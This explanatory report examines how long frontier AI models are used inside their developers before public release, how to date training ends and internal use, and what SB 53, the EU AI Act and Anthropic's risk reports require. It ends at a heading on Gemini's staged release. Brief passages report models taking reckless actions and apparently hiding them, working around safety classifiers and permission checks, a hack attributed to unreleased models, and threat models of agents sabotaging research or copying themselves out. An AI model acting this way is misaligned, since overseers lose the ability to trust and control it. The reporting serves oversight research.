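# How long frontier AI models exist before the public can use them: documented intervals between training, internal use and release

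## The steps between training a model and releasing it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models. Each model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the network on data. Developers have a new model well before ordinary customers do. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the most advanced models spend "weeks or months" inside their companies before a possible release.

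That range is wide partly because the models differ and partly because people start and end their measurements at different steps.

### From pretraining to general availability

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. Before it starts, the developer collects text, images and audio, removes duplicates and filters out harmful material. Training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. The result, called a base model, has learned a great deal about the world but makes a poor assistant because it mostly continues whatever text it receives.

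Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant or agent. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as code that passes its tests. They alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so the date on which training ends is partly their choice.

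Throughout training, the developer saves snapshots, which are copies of the model at a particular moment. Several variants of a model can also exist at the same time. Anthropic described some variants of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in 2026, in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. One was a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which lets testers see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

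Internal use begins once a snapshot is good enough for the developer's own staff and systems to use it for real work beyond testing, such as writing code, running experiments or generating training data for the next model. Definitions differ, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also counts released models if they do sensitive work inside the company. Early signs in the training of Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it arranged a 24-hour alignment review before opening an early version to wide internal use on 24 February. The review checked whether the model might damage internal systems.

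In outside testing, government bodies and independent evaluators look for dangerous abilities such as hacking or help with weapons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release on 7 August, and spent three of those weeks on active work. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, this was apparently the longest documented access among recent models.

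The next step is a restricted release, in which the developer gives the model only to chosen outsiders, such as trusted testers, partners and people admitted from a waitlist. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. A model is generally available when any ordinary customer in the main markets can use it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues recommended in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that developers widen access gradually, basing each step on evidence from the one before. They also advised developers not to promise customers or investors a firm release date, because a bad test result should be able to delay it.

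Some models are never released. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that a company can keep a model for its own use temporarily or for the model's whole life. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. One participant predicted that companies would hold back the large model and sell cheaper ones trained on its outputs. The wait for a model held back this way has no known end. Statisticians call such an interval censored, and leaving censored intervals out of an average makes the typical wait look shorter than it is.

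### Why the steps overlap

Developers start some of these steps before finishing earlier ones. During the late training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots for provisional use, which a growing number of employees adopted. OpenAI also used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 internally. Pistillo collects both cases from the companies' system cards.

Outside testers often start on an unfinished version of a model, because a month of testing that began only after post-training ended would add a month to the schedule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September 2026 models describes external evaluators testing different iterations, some with training against harmful answers and some without. Internal use is also a demanding test. Monitoring of internal use caught those same models, in rare cases, working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. A developer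 that finds such problems early can still change the training.

A model may also help to build itself or related models, so training and use can overlap. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its research team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

Internal use can start before training ends, so it can last longer than the gap between the end of training and the release. The early version that staff used also differs slightly from the model that customers get. If a company has used a model "since February", the finished model may not have existed in February.

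### Deploying a system and releasing a model

A model is the trained network. A system is the model together with what the developer builds around it, such as a chat window, web access, filters that block dangerous requests, and software that lets the model use tools. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes system deployment from model release, though people often treat "deploy" and "release" as synonyms. System deployment makes a model available for real-world use with its tools and interfaces. Model release gives others access to the model itself. They may download the weights or use an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's.

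A developer can deploy a model without releasing it, for example in a coding agent that only the company's own engineers can use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment, meaning that a system is available only to the organisation that developed it.

One model can also be offered through two systems with different kinds of access. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards, while Mythos has looser safeguards and only vetted people and organisations get direct access. The earlier Fable 5 had the same arrangement. When Anthropic put it on general sale in June 2026, its safeguards redirected certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as described in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).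 The public could therefore use Fable 5 for most work from June, but that date does not mark public access to everything the underlying model could do.

### Two intervals, a cadence and a lead

The training-to-release interval is the time from the end of training to general availability. "The end of training" can mean the end of pretraining or of post-training, so the figure means little unless the reader knows which. The internal-use interval is the time from first wide internal use to general availability.

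Suppose a company trains a model named Tern. (Tern is invented, and so are its dates.)

| Date | Step | Months before general availability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Pretraining ends | 9 |
| 1 July | Staff across the company start using a snapshot for real work | 5 |
| 1 September | Outside testers receive a later snapshot | 3 |
| 1 October | Post-training ends and the company saves the final snapshot | 2 |
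| 1 November | Twenty partner firms get access | 1 |
| 1 December | Any customer can use Tern | 0 |

How long a company has a model before the public does depends on which step the count starts from. If a journalist asked three employees about a hypothetical model called Tern, an engineer from the pretraining team might say nine months, a programmer who worked with it every day might say five, and the manager who signed off the final snapshot might say two. All three would be telling the truth. If the journalist then compared Tern's two months with nine months for a rival's model, the article could report a large difference between companies whose schedules were identical.

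The release date can also vary. Someone at a partner firm would say that the release came on 1 November, which shortens every interval by a month. That is a small change to a nine-month interval, but it halves a two-month one.

Pistillo describes the six months before GPT-4's release in March 2023 as a period of internal availability, while *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* describes them as time spent on safety research, risk assessment and iteration.

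Release cadence is the time between one public release and the next, which is different from how long each model waits to be released. Suppose the company releases Tern's predecessor on 1 September, Tern on 1 December and Tern's successor on 1 March. Its cadence is three months, even though each model takes nine months to get from the end of pretraining to the public, because the company works on several models at once. In a steady pipeline, the average number of models between the end of pretraining and release is the interval divided by the cadence, here 9 ÷ 3 = 3. The company could release a model every six weeks by working on six at a time, and no single model would reach the public any sooner. More frequent releases are therefore not, on their own, evidence that the wait has shortened.

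(Developers can also build several releases on one base model. The clock that starts at the end of pretraining then started once for all of them, and each later release shows a longer "interval" even if nobody held anything back.)

Internal lead is how far a developer's best unreleased model is ahead of the best model the public can use. It is a difference in capability, though people often express it in months. If Tern's successor keeps to the same timetable, staff will have been using it widely since 1 October, two months before the public gets Tern, so releasing Tern won't bring the lead to zero. But if a rival already sells a model better than both, the company has no lead despite its nine-month interval. When progress is faster, an interval of the same length covers a larger gain in capability. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too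 unsafe* that, by November 2026, sources were describing unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones.

### What the wait means for warnings

If AI ever causes a catastrophe, there may be warning signs first, such as a model deceiving the people who check it or breaking into systems its developer thought secure. Before release, a model runs mostly inside the company that developed it, so outsiders may not learn what it does there until its release. Work with the model can continue during that time.

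METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists what could go wrong between training and release: thieves could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or an AI agent with an unintended goal could sabotage research or copy itself off the company's machines. A safety test just before the public launch comes too late to prevent any of these, and if the company has kept the model secret, the public doesn't know to ask about it. METR called on developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use.

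Anthropic staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public announcement, by Maheshwari and colleagues' count. The published *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that during testing and early internal use, the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and that in rare cases earlier versions seemed to hide that they had done so. In the same passage, Anthropic wrote that because the model was usually so reliable, staff had come to use it broadly, often with more freedom and less human involvement than earlier models.

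With Tern the delay would be longer. If it first deceived its users in mid-July, the public might hear of the deception in December, after staff had worked with Tern for four and a half months and moved on to its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that what a company does with its internal models shapes which models everyone else will get, and when.

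A dangerous model can do harm whether it is released or kept internal. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, who also reported that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that long delays also make it harder for society to understand the technology in time to react, because they widen the gap between internal and public models.

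News of a model can get out before its release because a developer can publish early, employees can talk, and outside testers see some of what staff see. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours periodic risk assessments of a whole company over the usual practice of assessing a single model when it is publicly deployed, so warnings would come on a regular schedule rather than at launch. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, already requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that the law does not specify what developers must disclose about the models themselves or how much of that information the public may see.

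## How to date the end of training

Developers announce releases, but they rarely announce that a model has finished training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published unusually detailed measurements of the company's pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, which measures how poorly each model predicts text it has not seen. But these figures don't show when any training run ended. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the chart places the models by release or evaluation date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) also uses release dates to calculate how fast the loss was falling.

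Outsiders therefore have to work out the end of training from other evidence, most of which gives a range of dates at best.

### The evidence, from strongest to weakest

The best evidence is a published statement by the developer that names both a date and a stage, such as "pretraining ended in March". The developer knows when each stage ended, and others can hold it to what it published. If it says only that "training" ended in March, readers have to guess which stage it means, and a wrong guess can put their estimate off by months.

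A training window in a model card, the short technical description that a developer publishes with a model, is good evidence of when training ended, though not the best. The window usually runs from one month to another and covers both pretraining and post-training. Its end shows when all training was over, but pretraining may have ended much earlier.

For many closed models, the best evidence is a remark by an executive. Executives have good information, but they speak loosely and often want to promote the product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once said only that a Claude Sonnet model had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. Remarks about past events are much better evidence than forecasts.

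The reliability of a press report depends on the reporter's source. Press reports are most useful when they show that a model was still in training on a particular day, because training cannot have ended before then. A report that a model is "nearly ready" is consistent with almost any end date.

Next come estimates from computing power, which give the length of a training run:

run length = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × fraction of that speed achieved)

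Thompson (2023) reproduces a leaked account of GPT-4's training that gives about 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations on roughly 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, running at 32% to 36% of their peak speed. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, so the run would have taken 89 to 100 days. The leak gives 90 to 100 days, which shows only that its numbers agree with each other. gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that outsiders usually estimate the largest runs at three to four months. But a run's length gives an end date only if the start date is known, and developers rarely publish that either.

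The knowledge cutoff is the weakest evidence of when training ended, but it is the easiest to find, so people are tempted to use it for more than it can prove.

### Why a knowledge cutoff gives only an earliest date

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. If a model can accurately describe news from December 2023, some of its training took place after that news came out. The cutoff doesn't show how much later training ended. After collecting the data, the developer still has to prepare it and train on it. GPT-4 had a cutoff of September 2021, for example, but Thompson puts the end of its training in August 2022.

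*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) found no declared cutoff for 12 of the 35 models it compared. To measure cutoffs independently, the researchers had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 about unpredictable events, roughly seven for each week. They scored each model's answers from 0 to 2 and used a statistical method to find the dates at which its scores suddenly fell.

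The measured date was often earlier than the declared one. OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, but the model's scores fell in September 2023. When asked for its own cutoff, the model answered September 2021. xAI's Grok 4 was wrong by a year when asked the same question, so a model's own answer is not a reliable way to date it.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, explain why a model's knowledge can seem older than its newest data. They collected a version of each of Wikipedia's 5,000 most edited articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and checked which month's versions each model predicted best. They call the best-predicted month the model's effective cutoff. Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of its Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama models' training data included a Wikipedia copy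 from 2023, but they predicted the 2019 versions best.

The researchers traced this gap to two causes. New scrapes of the web contain a lot of old text, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles. Software for removing duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly, so a model's training data may include many old versions of an article and only one new version.

An effective cutoff that is too old is still a valid earliest date for the end of training, since training did end after it. But it leaves a range of possible end dates that is years wide. A declared cutoff, where there is one, usually narrows that range. A single correct answer about a later event is poor evidence for a later cutoff, because the model may have guessed. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a tennis match, where a guess has a 50% chance of being right.

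### Checking cutoffs against known dates

Treating a model's data cutoff as the end of its training can produce a large error. Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, and the model card that comes with the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* gives a pretraining cutoff of September 2022 and a training window from January to July 2023. Some of the post-training data dates from as late as July. The licence gives the release date as 18 July (Meta, 2023). Counting from the cutoff would suggest that Meta held a finished model for more than nine months, but the actual wait after post-training was under three weeks.

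The end of Llama 2's pretraining is harder to date. The largest version took 1,720,320 chip-hours, or about 36 days if it ran on 2,000 chips, a plausible number. Pretraining could therefore have ended in February or much later, so the data cutoff could be as little as four months before the end of pretraining.

Llama 3.1 has no published training window. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the model card for the family, gives a data cutoff of December 2023 and a release date of 23 July 2024. On 18 April 2024, DailyAI's *Meta drops two versions of the Llama 3 model* (2024) reported that Meta was still training a version with about 400 billion weights, which became Llama 3.1 405B. InfoQ (2024) repeated this in May, but perhaps relied on what Meta had said in April, so 18 April is the safer date. Training ended in the 14 weeks between then and the release.

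Estimating the end date from computing power does not narrow it much. The 405B model took 30.84 million chip-hours, which would be 54 days on the 24,000-chip clusters InfoQ mentions, or 80 days on 16,000 chips. If Meta had started on 1 January, right after the cutoff, it would have finished on 23 February or 21 March. Yet reporters described the model as still in training in mid-April. Either the run started later, or Meta had moved on to post-training and reporters called that "training" too.

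The table also includes Grok 3, since an executive posted about when its pretraining ended. The errors are measured from the last day of the cutoff month, which makes them as small as possible.

| Model | Declared cutoff | End of training | Release | Error from treating the cutoff as the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | September 2022 | July 2023 (post-training) | 18 July 2023 | 9 to 10 months |
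| Llama 3.1 405B | December 2023 | 18 April to 23 July 2024 (stage unclear) | 23 July 2024 | 3½ to 7 months |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | Early January 2025 (pretraining) | 19 February 2025 | 1 to 1½ months |

The errors differ too much for a standard correction to work. Adding Llama 2's nine months to Grok 3's cutoff would put the end of Grok 3's training in August 2025, six months after xAI released it. The three rows also don't show that the error is shrinking over time, because they come from two companies and don't all measure the same stage.

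### Grok 3, dated from a post

Shilov's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes Musk's post on X: "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2." This is good evidence for an executive's remark, because it names the stage of training and describes something that had already happened. But it gives only the latest possible date, since pretraining could have ended some days before the post. *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, a set of notes on the launch event a few weeks later, puts the end of pretraining in early January 2025.

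Pęzik and colleagues give 19 February as the release date, six to seven weeks after pretraining ended. Grok 3's results on their questions are consistent with these dates. Its scores did not drop until mid-December 2024, a few weeks after the November cutoff that xAI declared and a few weeks before pretraining was reportedly complete.

Musk's forecast was less exact. On 13 February he told a conference in Dubai that the public would see Grok 3 in a matter of weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). It came out six days later. Releases don't usually come earlier than forecast, but a reader who had relied on this forecast would have dated the release too late.

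According to the launch notes, the model was improving daily. If xAI was still changing Grok 3 in the week of its launch, post-training did not end before the release, and the six or seven weeks include work on the model as well as waiting.

### Refreshed data, shared bases and unfinished post-training

The cutoff method works best when a developer collects data once, pretrains one model on it, tunes that model and releases it. Llama 2 came fairly close to this process, but many newer models don't.

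Developers add fresh data late in training, which makes the cutoff harder to interpret. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two main stages, pretraining and post-training. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a third for its model MAI-Thinking-1, called mid-training, which comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning and gives more weight to science, mathematics and code. If a developer adds recent text during such a stage, the cutoff shows only that mid-training ended after that date. Pretraining may have ended before it, contrary to the usual rule.

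Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has refreshed a model's training data. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, scored well on questions about events up to February 2023, moderately on those up to December 2024, and close to zero after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have first pretrained it on data ending in early 2023 and later added a limited amount of newer material. But twelve of the models they tested, from nine developers, had scores that first fell between 12 and 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting data in the same fortnight, so a change in the questions or in the available web text seems a better explanation. The later fall, in December 2024, fits Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025 and is the one to use.

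Larger errors arise when several releases share a pretrained base. Pęzik and colleagues tested three releases from the Chinese company DeepSeek: a March 2025 update of V3, a May 2025 update of R1, and V3.1 from August 2025. The scores of all three fell in July 2024, as expected if they share a base. The apparent waits from that month to release are about nine, ten and thirteen months, but these could differ even if DeepSeek held none of the models back longer than the others.

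Grok 3 and Grok 4 may also share a base model. xAI declared the same training-data cutoff for both, November 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, dates Grok 4's release to 9 July 2025. If they share a base, the interval from the end of pretraining to release was six or seven weeks for Grok 3 and six months for Grok 4. Most of the longer interval would be time xAI spent making Grok 4 different from Grok 3, so the difference would not show that xAI had become more cautious.

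A company can train two separate base models on data that ends in the same month, so equal cutoffs don't prove a shared base. Pretraining loss is a better clue. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Two releases built on an unchanged base should therefore have the same loss on the same text. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Those results fit either a shared base or two separately trained bases of similar quality, so comparing losses is better for ruling out a shared base than for confirming one.

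Forum posts offer weaker evidence. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) inferred that two unreleased Anthropic models were snapshots from the same pretraining as public models because their dates coincided on a METR chart. That may be right, but a large company could also have two separate models ready at the same time.

Post-training can continue until launch, as it did with Grok 3. The end of post-training is then almost useless for measuring how long a developer waits, because the developer can keep improving the model until release. The interval looks short even if staff have been using earlier snapshots for a long time.

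For models of 2025 and 2026, shared base models complicate dating the most. Post-training usually continues until close to the release, so an outsider who takes the release date as the end of training may be wrong by only days or weeks. A shared base can add many months to the error, which grows with each new release built on that base. It also affects the models people most want to date, since reinforcement learning now produces large gains without a new base. Refreshed data comes second, mainly because an outsider who sees a recent data cutoff may assume a recent pretraining run when the developer has only added a few months of text to last year's model.

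### Stating the date as a range

An honest date for the end of training is usually a range with a confidence level. The following rule keeps the strong evidence from lending its authority to the weak:

1. Name the stage. If the source says only "training", write that the stage is unclear.
2. For the earliest date, use the last day on which a credible source had the stage still under way. Without one, use the declared cutoff, but apply it to pretraining only if the developer gives it as the cutoff of the pretraining data.
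3. For the latest date, use the day on which the developer first described the stage as complete. Without one, use the release date.
4. Give the whole range a confidence level, based on the weaker of its two ends.

Epoch AI labels entries in its database "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", and the same labels can be used here. A range is confident if both ends come from the developer's own documents or from a public release. It is likely if one end depends on an executive's remark or a press report. It is speculative if one end depends on an estimated run length or an assumed shared base.

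By this rule, Llama 2's post-training ended between 1 and 18 July 2023 (confident), and Grok 3's pretraining ended in early January 2025 (likely). Llama 3.1 405B's training ended between 18 April and 23 July 2024 (likely), though it is unclear which stage ended then. Claude Sonnet 4's last stage of training ended between January and 22 May 2025 (confident). That range is not very informative, as is common when the only dates are a cutoff and a release. Someone could narrow it by assuming a typical run length, but would have to label the result speculative.

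Any interval calculated from a range of possible end dates is also a range. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B between zero and 14 weeks after training ended. No evidence supports using the midpoint, seven weeks, as the estimate.

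## How to date the start of internal use

Nearly every known start date for internal use comes from the company itself or from an outsider it gave access to, because staff can use a model for months without leaving traces that others can test. A finished training run does leave traces, such as the model's knowledge cutoff. After a public release, users report problems, researchers run tests, journalists write articles and rivals study the product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that internal use generates no such signals.

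Before 2026, companies almost never published the date when internal use of a model began. The main public document about a model was its system card, which appears at release and mostly describes the version customers get. GPT-4's card, which reported six months of internal availability, was a rare exception. Companies also had commercial reasons for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues note that details about internal models could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before the model's release. Often there is also no obvious date to announce, because a company can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to more of its systems without declaring a new version.

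Charnock and colleagues, who want more disclosure, considered asking companies how long each internal model had been in use, but ranked this below questions about its tasks, its autonomy and how the company monitors it. A company could answer every question on their final list without saying when internal use began.

### System cards, staff posts and outside evaluators

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is the most useful so far because it gives both a date, 24 February 2026, and the kind of internal use that began then. Most cards are vaguer. For example, Pistillo quotes the Claude Opus 4.7 card, in which Anthropic wrote that it had used versions of the model "substantially internally before deploying it". This shows that internal use came before deployment, but it could have lasted two weeks or four months.

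Posts by staff can narrow the range of possible start dates. If an engineer writes on launch day that she has used the new model every day for two months, internal use began no later than two months before launch, and colleagues may have had the model even earlier. Her post doesn't show when wide use began, because she may have belonged to a small pilot group. Similar posts from the legal, sales and research departments would be better evidence of wide use than ten from the team that trained the model.

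Outside evaluators can also show that a model existed by a certain date. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report in May. According to METR's later progress report, the companies also shared nonpublic information about how they used the models internally.

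If one of those models came out on 1 June, its developer must have had a working version at least 11 weeks earlier, counting from the last day of the assessment. The true interval could be much longer, because METR was studying risk and did not need to establish when staff first used each model. The exercise also does not prove that all four companies were holding back something better than their public models, because a company's most capable internal model can be one that it already sells.

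### What counts as internal deployment

A source may give a clear date for "internal deployment" and still mislead, because authors disagree about what the phrase means.

Many authors follow Stix and colleagues in using "internal deployment" only for systems that the developer alone can access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* also requires the system to be operational, meaning that it performs tasks and produces value, which separates deployment from development. Meta's safety framework likewise limits the term to models that only Meta personnel can use. Pistillo cites a looser definition from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that allows a few outside experts access.

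Charnock and colleagues call a model internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" inside the company, meaning tasks that shape its AI research, development or core infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data, testing other models or doing safety research. They reject the requirement of exclusive access because, they argue, most of the risks don't depend on whether customers can also use the model. For example, a released model that can rewrite the code for training its successor needs as much supervision as an unreleased one. They prefer the term "unreleased models" for those that only the developer can use, and accept that these pose a separate problem, since outsiders can't easily judge how much damage a thief could do with one.

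The invented model Tern shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 50 employees got a snapshot for writing letters and meeting notes on 1 June, a month before Tern's company-wide introduction, and researchers first used it to write training code on 15 June. As before, outside testers got access on 1 September, partner firms on 1 November and the public on 1 December.

| What counts | Start | End | Length |
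|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer has access | 1 June | 1 September | 3 months |
| Only the developer and a few outside experts have access | 1 June | 1 November | 5 months |
| The model does privileged tasks | 15 June | When those tasks stop | 5½ months by general availability, and still running |
| Wide use by staff (the internal-use interval) | 1 July | 1 December | 5 months |

Here the start date varies by a month and the end date by three months or more. Two of the rows give an interval of five months, but they don't cover the same five months.

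The definition based on privileged tasks can put the start of internal deployment after the public release. If a company starts selling a model in March and first lets it change training code in May, internal deployment starts two months after release. This makes the definition unsuitable for measuring how long the public waits. It is probably the better definition for deciding which models need oversight, which is what Charnock and colleagues designed it for.

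The internal-use interval is imprecise because there is no agreed number of employees at which internal use becomes "wide". Tern's 50 pilot users would be a small fraction of a large company but most of the staff at a start-up. Good sources include the number of users or the names of their departments.

A "deployment" date may be the date of release rather than the start of internal use, unless the source specifies "internal" deployment. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed US federal law, defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody.

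### Anthropic's risk reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, calls for a report every three to six months. Each report must cover every model that is public on its coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication.

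Internal models get narrower coverage. Anthropic must include an internal model in a report only if it has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report, either from misalignment (harmful behaviour that its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings or from automated research. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* makes clear that Anthropic itself decides whether an internal model poses enough extra risk to qualify. Anthropic publishes a version of the report with some redactions and says where it has made them.

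The August report covered the period to 15 July and appeared on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That 30-day delay is the longest the policy allows. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but had become "quite a while".

If the report describes an internal model as in use on the coverage date, 15 July, that use began no later than that day. A model's absence from the February report doesn't show that its use began later, because Anthropic could have left out a model that it did not consider much riskier than the others. Even an accurate report can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February described Claude Opus 4.6 as the company's most capable model and the one its staff used most, but Mythos Preview went into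 wide internal use that same month.

The February report also says that Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, "like our other frontier models". This is evidence of a general practice, but it gives no durations. Many internal models will never appear in any report. The August report mentions Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic did not intend to release. When asked about it, Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many such exploratory versions (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

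Between the regular reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. Because the 30 days run from the determination, the publication date can't be used to date the start of internal use to within a month. If staff started using a model on 1 April and Anthropic made the determination on 1 July, it could publish on 31 July, four months after use began, and still comply.

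The rules change often. According to Anthropic's policy changelog (2026), the company revised the provision on these extra analyses on 26 May, and version 3.4 was the policy's fifth in under five months. A reader can't infer anything from a model's absence without checking which version applied at the time.

Outside review has not provided an independent check on the dates. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions. The reviewers expected different terms for future reviews. Reviewers with access to usage logs could easily establish the first day of wide use.

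### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires only "large frontier developers", the biggest companies that train frontier models, to send quarterly risk summaries to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. A developer can set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing, according to the office's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

Developers submit the summaries confidentially, and the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. They may not contain a start date anyway, since the law requires a summary of the risk assessment, not a history of the model's use.

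Companies that follow the law should have something close to a start date in their files. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The company therefore has to decide to begin extensive internal use, presumably on a particular day. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that the law doesn't define "extensively", so two companies could make this decision at quite different stages. Companies also don't have to publish the date.

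SB 53 requires developers to publish a new model's release date, along with other basic facts such as its intended uses, according to The National Law Review. This makes the end of the internal-use interval public, but the start stays in company files or, at best, in a confidential summary.

Reports of critical safety incidents could also help date internal use. A developer must report an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a public-safety authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident and whether it was associated with internal use. If an internal model caused an incident on 3 May, the state would know that the model was in use by that day, but the public would not, because these reports are also exempt from records requests.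 The state's annual incident summaries will be anonymised and do not begin until 1 January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires confidential quarterly summaries. Developers must also register with the state as companies, but they don't have to list their internal models.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, sets out what developers of the most capable models should report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. A company's report must describe how a model has been used and how the company expects it to be used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. This includes internal use before release. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not specify which details of internal use to disclose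 or which to make public, so even a thorough description might omit the date internal use began.

Another limitation is that the AI Office might not learn of a model's internal use until its release, months after that use began. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that the code requires detailed capability assessments only when a company releases a model externally, and that high-level policy documents are enough before then. Companies must report serious incidents sooner, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity.

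Pistillo explains in a May 2026 commentary that it is an open question whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. Article 3(11) supports coverage because it defines "putting into service" to include a developer's own use of a system. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development, but only until someone puts the system into service or places it on the market. Together, these provisions suggest that the exemption ends when the developer first uses the system for its own work. If so, the start of internal use would have legal consequences, and a company would need to be able to date it.

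The main counterargument rests on Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A company could argue that a model qualifies if it only helps researchers build better models. The word "solely" limits this argument, because a model that also writes product code or reviews the company's security has other purposes. Even so, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* cites scholars who worry that companies could avoid the Act by presenting commercial work as research. Most of the privileged tasks that Charnock and colleagues want companies to report are AI research and development, so the internal use that concerns them most also has the strongest claim to the exemption.

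## How to choose a release date when access widens in steps: the case of Gemini

A release is easier to date than internal use because the developer announces it, but one model can have several releases. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon, then its most capable model, to a group of cybersecurity organisations on 30 September 2026 and opened it to paying customers on 13 October. People who use Gemini for free got their first Gemini 4 model, the cheaper Hydrogen, on 12 November. A journalist could truthfully give any of these dates as the release date of Gemini 4.

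### Forms of partial access

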